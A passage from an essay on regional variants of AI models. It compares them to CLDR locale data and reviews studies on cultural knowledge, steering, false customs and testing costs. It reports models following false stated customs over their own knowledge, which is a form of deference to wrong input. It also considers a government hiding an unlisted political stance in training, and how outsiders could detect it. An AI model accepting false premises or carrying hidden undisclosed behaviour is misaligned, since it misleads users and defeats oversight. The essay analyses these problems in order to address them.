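| Name of the lake | "Lac Corvin (Lac de Lastre)" | Both countries' registers | The developer | Yes, in the user's own writing | The global rule of giving both names |
| Advice on caring for an elderly parent | Explain that many families expect to provide care at home and others don't; ask about the user's situation | Survey and residents' panel | The panel, within global rules | Yes, by stating a view | Global rules on honesty and objectivity |

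A real file would leave out the first row, since a model that found no value for Corvenne would get "metric" from the world default anyway. The row for emergency numbers has to be filled in. If it were empty and the model fell back on general French, it might tell someone whose father had collapsed to dial 15, the number for an ambulance in France. A model can sensibly inherit the form of address from the language, but it is dangerous to inherit anything that depends on where the user is in the same way.

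Vetters, the government, the developer and a residents' panel also each control at least one row, and users can override most rows, so nobody has to settle who should govern "the Corvenne model" as a whole. Lastria's government could object to the order of the lake's names without reopening the question of "tu", and a user who got the wrong country's employment law could identify the row that caused the error.

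### Where the comparison breaks down

A date formatter fetches a pattern, inserts the date and produces the same result every time. A language model may have the right value available and not use it, even for units of measurement. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested models on 4,992 constructed conversations with users from ten countries. Some contained clues to the user's country, such as a French shop or phone number. Each ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed, and the researchers scored most of them on whether the model chose the right unit.

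After one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. Its choice of units improved much more slowly. With no clues, several models guessed that the user was American yet answered in metric units. Units also need more than one field, because Britons mix metric and imperial. The researchers left Britain out of the questions on distance and room size for that reason.

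Behaviour is also open-ended. A program looks up a CLDR field by name, and if no locale in the chain has a name for Qatar, it prints the code "QA", so anyone can see the gap. A model asked about something its variant doesn't cover will normally still answer as fluently as usual, which makes the gap harder to notice. The Corvenne table covers care for an elderly parent but not what to do when two sisters disagree about who should provide it. A developer could add a row for that, but users would soon ask about other cases the table doesn't cover, such as a brother who lives abroad.

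Fields in a model can also affect one another. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three small models along two World Values Survey scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash draft two-option dilemmas, then selected 600 by hand. A typical dilemma is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

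Their main method, activation steering, changes a model's internal state while it answers. They recorded the state when the model read a dilemma with one option and again with the opposite option, then averaged the differences over many dilemmas. This gave a direction, v. Adding a multiple of it to the state h gives

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Pushing a model along one scale also moved it along the other. The same thing happened when the researchers used written instructions, or instructions and steering together. The two scales are correlated in human surveys too, so the models may have picked up a real pattern. But a developer who wanted to change only how a model treats religion would probably change its views on personal freedom as well.

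*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found something similar when it set several values at once. A strong setting for universalism, meaning concern for all people, could lower a model's conformity even when conformity was set to increase. CLDR's fields sometimes collide too, as when two territories have the same name, but software can detect identical strings. No equally simple check would show that a rule about elderly parents had changed a model's advice on taking a job overseas.

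A norm is also hard to look up because it needs interpretation. "Show the day before the month" has one meaning, but a model given the rule "Respect the expectation that children care for their parents" must still work out what to say to a woman whose father used to hit her. OpenAI says the preamble to its Model Spec should help when it is unclear how to apply a rule in the document. Applying a rule this way is more like a court interpreting a statute than a phone looking up a value in CLDR, and two competent readers can reach different answers.

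### Three ways to put a variant into a model

A developer could put the Corvenne variant into a model through written instructions, reference material that the model consults, or further training. In all three cases, outsiders can't edit the company's chatbot and can only ask the company for a change. It therefore matters whether they can find what they object to and whether the company could reverse it without changing anything else.

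| Method | What outsiders could inspect | How the company could reverse one choice |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The full text, if published | Edit or delete a line |
| Retrieved reference material | The documents and their dates, if published | Replace a document |
| Further training | The training examples, if published, but not where the model stores the result | Train again, or return to an older model and lose other changes |

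System instructions, which a model receives before the conversation starts, are the easiest method to inspect, but reading an instruction doesn't show how it will change the model's behaviour. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' survey answers were from those of people in several countries, with and without an instruction naming a country. The Japan instruction reduced DeepSeek V3.1's distance to Japanese answers from 252 to 98, but GPT-5's only from 255 to 253. The Iran instruction left GPT-5 about as far from Iranian answers as before, but reduced its distance to Chinese answers from 237 to 84. The France instruction moved DeepSeek further from French answers. Both models are now old, but outsiders could not have predicted the Iran result by reading the instruction.

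Instructions also can't supply facts that a model lacks. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested whether giving models a persona, such as a professor, helped them answer questions about the Igbo, a people of Nigeria. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points for one small Llama model and by 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini. It fell by 8.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, though many of that model's responses were empty. Every persona helped the Llama model, so it probably improved because having a persona led it to answer more carefully.

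Retrieved material is better for facts. The developer gives the model a collection of documents, and software finds the relevant ones before the model answers. Corvenne's statutes and emergency numbers would suit this method, because an official could correct a page without anyone retraining the model. One team in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge across cultures, explored web searches tailored to a region and language as a lighter alternative to training. But live search results can change from day to day, so nobody can freeze them as CLDR freezes a release. A fixed, dated collection would be much easier to check, though it still wouldn't specify how the model should use a document on family customs.

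Further training is the hardest method to inspect because it adjusts a great many numbers inside the model at once, and no single one stores the name of the lake. According to eWeek, OpenAI would use this method for the UAE version. Training can also have unintended effects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to imitate particular groups of people in surveys, then checks for such effects by testing whether the models' imitation of other groups has changed.

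Some kinds of training are easy to undo, but their results are no easier to read. The cultural "experts" built by Feng and colleagues are sets of learned numbers that the model receives in place of a written instruction. They leave the original model unchanged, so a developer can easily remove one, but a Corvennois who opened the file would learn nothing from it. The system also has a rough form of inheritance. When no expert is a close enough match, it sorts the experts into clusters and chooses from those nearest the centre of the cluster closest to the user. This choice depends on a distance calculation and can differ between two people in the same street, whereas in CLDR people choose Australia's parent locale and publish the choice.

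Developers should therefore use instructions for short rules, reference documents for facts, and further training only for things that neither can do well, perhaps including a local dialect. When they do use further training, they can still publish a description of the behaviour they were aiming for.

### What a partial specification is worth

A developer can list the choices that fit in a field even if some norms don't. CLDR is also incomplete, since the Unicode Consortium includes only the data in common use for basic services and not everything software might need about a region, but it has still been useful.

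The same approach would cover some of the most consequential defaults in AI. Emergency numbers and the employment law that applies in each country can both be listed in a table, and getting either wrong can do serious harm. Spelling out the steps also seems to help models. When Miao and colleagues told models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country.

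The family row's value can't determine every answer, but the row is useful too, mostly for its other columns. These show people in Corvenne that a panel of residents wrote the guidance and that they can override it. They can then complain that the panel was unrepresentative, or that the model doesn't follow the guidance. Without the row, they would have to guess whether anyone had made a decision.

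A published list of regional differences can look complete when it isn't. A government could publish five harmless rows about units and phone numbers, then have a political stance added in training. One remedy, based on inheritance in CLDR, is to require a regional variant to match the general version in everything it doesn't list. An unlisted political stance would then break a published rule, and outsiders could look for it by asking both versions the same questions.

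No current model would fully satisfy that rule, because models already give answers that differ between languages in ways nobody planned, as Chupilkin found for the war in Ukraine. A developer that adopted the rule would have to publish these differences as known faults, much as CLDR's release notes list known issues, and work through them. That would be embarrassing at first, but it would distinguish deliberate differences from accidental ones.

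## Whether models keep to regional variants, and how variants are tested and updated

If a developer published a variant for Corvenne, people there would still need to know whether the model followed it. Recent tests suggest that models usually follow a norm when someone spells it out, even if the norm is false, but often fail to follow one when given only the user's country.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

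The most detailed evidence comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on customs in 75 countries. It took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide, and used a language model to turn them into 9,261 short situations. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. Indonesians don't usually open gifts straight away, so the correct advice is to set it aside.

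The researchers tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each situation, each model chose between two answers and, separately, wrote its own advice. The researchers also varied what they told the model about the country and the custom. Two other models judged the written advice, and human raters agreed with their judgments about 86% of the time.

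| What the model was told, besides the situation | Written advice correct: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Choice between two answers correct: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% | 69.9–77.8% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% | 75.6–87.3% |
| The custom, but not the country | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% | 85.6–97.8% |
| The country and the custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 93.4–98.3% |
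| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% | 29.1–44.0% |

When the models weren't told the country, their written advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) more often than those of the other 70 countries, by 21.8 percentage points for Llama, 26.3 for Gemma and 23.6 for Qwen. When the models only had to choose an answer, the gap was 7.9 points for Llama and 11.2 for Qwen, while Gemma did better on the other 70 countries by 1.4 points. Naming the country reduced the gap in written advice to between 7 and 9 points.

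The two formats give such different results because choosing an answer only requires the model to recognise the custom, since one of the two options already mentions setting the gift aside. A real user doesn't list the options, so the model has to bring up the custom unprompted. Even when the models knew the country and had chosen the right answer, their written advice matched the custom in only 65% to 81% of cases. When it didn't match, the advice often left the custom out or mentioned it as one possibility, rather than contradicting it. A developer that tested a variant with multiple-choice questions would therefore overestimate how well it worked.

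*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap for taboos. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, both small, old models, could recognise a taboo but still broke it when a question in English only hinted at it. Across all the models tested, violation rates on questions designed as traps ranged from 64% to 92%.

The results also suggest wording a variant as a specific action rather than a general value. For some situations, Arif and colleagues told the models only about a relevant value, such as the importance of not causing offence, and this worked no better overall than naming the country. A row that says "Set gifts aside to open later" will probably work better than one that says "Respect local ideas of modesty".

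### When the stated norm is wrong

When given false customs, the models gave correct advice much less often than when given no information. In the multiple-choice format, they did worse than random guessing, so they were actively choosing the false custom. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept a false custom, apparently because it made the claim more believable.

Llama and Gemma still contained the correct information, but the false statement had more influence on their answers. When the researchers blocked that influence inside the models, Llama returned to the correct advice in 89% of the cases it had got right when given only the country, and Gemma did so in 86%.

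How much the models relied on the false custom depended on its apparent source. If the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 8% of the advice was correct. If the user briefly expressed doubt, the figure rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen.

This is a problem for variants that rely on reference documents. If someone typed the wrong number for lake rescue into Corvenne's file, a model might well repeat it, and a note crediting the interior ministry would make the model less likely to flag the error. People therefore have to check the file as carefully as they check the model.

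Training can make models more sceptical of stated customs. After Arif and colleagues trained the three models on examples that corrected false customs, the rate of correct advice when the stated custom was false rose to between 85% and 93%, even for eight countries missing from the training data. The rate fell by 5 to 7 points when the stated custom was true. The harm may be greater than this drop suggests because, as the researchers warn, a more sceptical model can also dismiss someone who accurately describes a custom of their own community.

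### Whether newer models do better

All three models in that experiment are far smaller than today's leading models, and Llama-3.1 dates from 2024. Qwen, the newest and largest of the three, resisted false customs best, so leading models may resist them even better. The same may not apply to knowledge of customs.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These four are much closer to today's best models, though newer ones have overtaken them. The study used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 150 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The models had to predict each society's average rating.

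The models predicted differences between societies that were, on average, less than half the real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more about such differences. None of the four detected the difference that the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

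When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its predictions for the United States. But the ratings weren't especially close to the survey answers Americans gave.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative, though students' answers were almost identical to everyone's. The study also measured what models predict, not how they behave. Still, a developer can't tell a model to "follow Algerian norms" and expect it to fill in the details; someone who knows Algeria has to write them down.

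### The same instructions in different models

A regional variant can also fail because the developer changes the underlying model. An audit of how models would direct robots shows that this effect can be large.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, adapted the Moral Machine, a 2016–17 online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. They asked instead whom a robot should help first. For example, a hotel robot in a fire must choose between three wheelchair users and one, and a station robot must rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller.

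The experiment tested every combination of nine scenarios, four models, four sets of instructions and four country-language pairs: the United States in English, China in Chinese, Japan in Japanese and Mexico in Spanish. The models made 100 decisions for each of the 576 combinations, for a total of 57,600.

Ng and Kasneci then compared the countries two at a time. If people in Mexico favour the young more strongly than people in Japan do, a model that tracks the difference should favour the young more often in the Mexican version. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is

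τ = (C − D) / N

where C is the number of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the human data, D is the number it puts in the opposite order, and N is the number of all pairs, including ties. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

The overall score was 0.09. GPT-4o scored 0.01, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 0.07 and DeepSeek R1 −0.05. Mistral Large was the outlier at 0.32, and its developer has published too little about its training to explain why. Even Mistral overshot in a third of its cells, where it placed the country roughly correctly relative to the others but mostly chose the option that people there tend to reject.

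Adding the country to the instructions didn't improve the overall score. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.32, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because the examples hinted at the answer. Ng and Kasneci dispute that the hints explain the gain, because the effect was so uneven. GPT-4o didn't improve, and in choices between many people and few, the models tracked the human data less often with the examples than without them.

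GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite are well behind today's best models, and opinions about car crashes may not apply to hotels. A high score wouldn't necessarily be good. People in all four countries tend to favour sparing people of higher status, but a rehabilitation robot shouldn't help a chief executive before a homeless patient. Ng and Kasneci say their benchmark describes preferences and doesn't prescribe what a robot should do.

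The difference between models is harder to dismiss. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. A railway company that switched its robots from one model to the other would have reversed their priorities, even with the same instructions.

### How many failures the tests miss

Someone has to judge whether an answer suits a place, and neither people nor machines do this reliably. The clearest evidence comes from *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,448 prompts in eight languages, including English. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture. Local teams wrote the prompts for Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, and people translated them into local languages.

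Pluralis scores safety and cultural appropriateness separately because its prompts raise different kinds of problems. One prompt shows a clock with the question "Should I gift this?" Giving a clock is harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Another prompt is about packing an e-cigarette, which is legal in many places but not in Singapore.

Three local raters assessed each response in a sample. The researchers used those ratings to tune a panel of AI judges, which then scored three open models from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The researchers withheld the models' names, but the smallest has 10 to 20 billion parameters and the largest has more than 100 billion.

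The smallest model's score for cultural appropriateness in Singapore was 0.25 in English, 0.62 in Malay and 1.00 in Tamil (lower is better). On Bangladesh's prompts, however, the middle-sized model did better in Bengali than in English. The largest model scored 0 for safety on Pakistan's English prompts but 0.41 for appropriateness, so a developer that tested only for safety would have found nothing wrong. Three leading commercial models mistook poisonous camphor cubes for sugar when a user sent a picture and asked in Tamil whether the cubes were edible.

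These scores are rough. The fractions suggest that many rest on only 17 to 31 responses, and a model's grade could range from "Excellent" to "Poor" depending on which judge was stricter. Most importantly, for models that seldom failed, the judges missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found. Parrish and colleagues therefore recommend using the judges to sort and analyse responses, but say the judges can't replace people.

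Raters don't always agree, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among raters was above 0.9 for Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 for India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Singapore's high score may partly reflect the fact that its raters worked in Malay and Tamil groups and none represented the Chinese majority. Agreement among Korean raters was above 0.9 on prompts in English but about 0.5 on those in Korean. When raters disagree this much, a developer should report the split instead of treating the majority's answer as correct.

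### The cost of keeping variants current

Changes in customs and laws affect both locale data and the regional variants of AI models, but the variants are also affected when developers replace the model. CLDR already had 6,769 fields for English and 6,850 for Japanese in 2019, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Locale Coverage*. CLDR's contributors can manage so many because a field keeps its value until somebody changes it. A new release of an AI model, however, can alter the behaviour that every field describes, even if nobody has edited the variant.

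Suppose a developer maintains variants for 40 regions, each with 200 fields, and releases four models a year. The table shows how many answers it would have to check.

| What the developer wants | Calculation | Answers to check each year |
|---|---|---|
| One check of every field | 40 × 200 × 4 | 32,000 |
| A 95% chance of catching any field that fails in 5% of answers | 32,000 × 59 | 1,888,000 |
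| The same, with an AI judge that misses 65% of failures | 32,000 × 170 | 5,440,000 |
| One check of every pair of fields, in case they interfere | 40 × 19,900 × 4 | 3,184,000 |

If a model fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. The figure of 170 is optimistic because it assumes that the judge misses failures at random. A judge that mistakes camphor for sugar will probably do so every time.

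Most of this work is avoidable because a simple program can check whether an answer uses kilometres or contains the right emergency number, so a developer can run thousands of those checks with little effort. If that leaves 50 fields per region for people to judge, with five answers per field, three raters per answer and two minutes per rating, four releases a year would take 4,000 hours in total, or 100 hours per region. A large developer could easily afford that. Five answers would almost always expose a field that failed half the time, but would have only a 23% chance of exposing one that failed 5% of the time, which may be acceptable for family advice.

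Testers can't prove that a variant matches the general version in everything the variant doesn't list, however large their budget, because nobody can write down everything that would need checking. They can only sample, and they should concentrate on subjects where someone has a motive to interfere, such as elections and the government.

Behaviour variants also need a fast way to reflect changes in the law between scheduled releases. If a country's notice period changed on 1 January and the next release came out in June, the model would give employees the wrong answer for five months. The Unicode Consortium releases CLDR twice a year and issues smaller releases in between when standard codes for things like currencies or time zones change. It also released version 35.1 for a new Japanese era, according to its *CLDR 35* (2019). Version 48 had five follow-ups in 2026, three of them only to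 keep up with the time zone database.

### When nobody maintains a variant

CLDR also shows that a locale can lose coverage when contributors leave. In October 2025, seven locales reached "modern" coverage, the level needed for a complete user interface. A year later, three of them had fallen back. Romansh, from Switzerland, and Shan, from Myanmar, dropped one level, and Bashkir, from Russia, dropped two. The Unicode Consortium raises the requirements for the upper levels with each release, so their data may not have become worse.

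This is discouraging for people who worked to reach the top level, but it lets a software maker see that Bashkir needs attention before relying on it. An AI developer could publish a level for each variant on each new model, along with the date when residents last checked it. Otherwise a variant untested for three releases would look the same as one tested last week. If the tests lapsed, the developer could return the untested fields to the general version, but for emergency numbers and employment law it should make the model ask the user or send them to an official source.

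### Who could do the testing

Developers have the best access to their models but also an interest in good results. Pluralis has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from universities, a Singaporean government agency and Korea's AI Safety Institute. It follows the rules of MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, and withholds the names of the models and the judges. Withholding the judges' names makes sense because developers might otherwise tune their models to score well with those judges. But users, such as a Tamil speaker in Singapore, can't find out which model to avoid if the models aren't named.

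Public institutes could test variants and publish the names. They are well placed to check answers about their own country's laws, but a government might count an answer that follows a political line as a success. Universities and language associations, including some outside the country, should therefore be able to run the same tests. They would need access to both the regional and the general version, with fixed version numbers, some weeks before release. Arif and colleagues could trace how false customs affected Llama and Gemma only because those models are open, whereas outsiders could find the same failure in a closed model but not its cause.

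### Whether tests freeze stereotypes

Many researchers object that cultural tests treat everyone in a country as alike and soon become outdated. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks and identified six recurring faults, including equating countries with cultures and overlooking differences within them. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) criticises such tests as circular, because an answer counts as good if it resembles the benchmark and nobody explains why the benchmark is right.

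The objection applies to *The Culture Within*, which includes a situation that assumes Thais avoid criticising colleagues directly. Many may do so, but a model trained to score well could give bad advice to a Thai manager whose team prefers bluntness. Parrish and colleagues accept that their own ratings capture a single moment and plan to have people rate the material again for future versions.

Doing without cultural tests would also have drawbacks. Eriksson and colleagues found that models make societies look too similar, so users outside the United States would be left with the models' idea of America, and nobody would be measuring the problem.

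Better tests are possible. *CURE* (2025) scores the reasoning in a model's free responses as well as its multiple-choice answers. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that irrelevant changes in a prompt's style can shift a model's expressed values as much as cultural cues do, so testers should ask each question in several wordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues want the communities concerned to help design and check the tests.

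Developers should also test whether users can override a custom. A tester could say that they work in Bangkok and want blunt feedback, then check that the model gives it. This test doesn't depend on any claim about what Thais are like. If a test does depend on such a claim, residents could set a date when the test expires unless someone confirms that the claim still holds.
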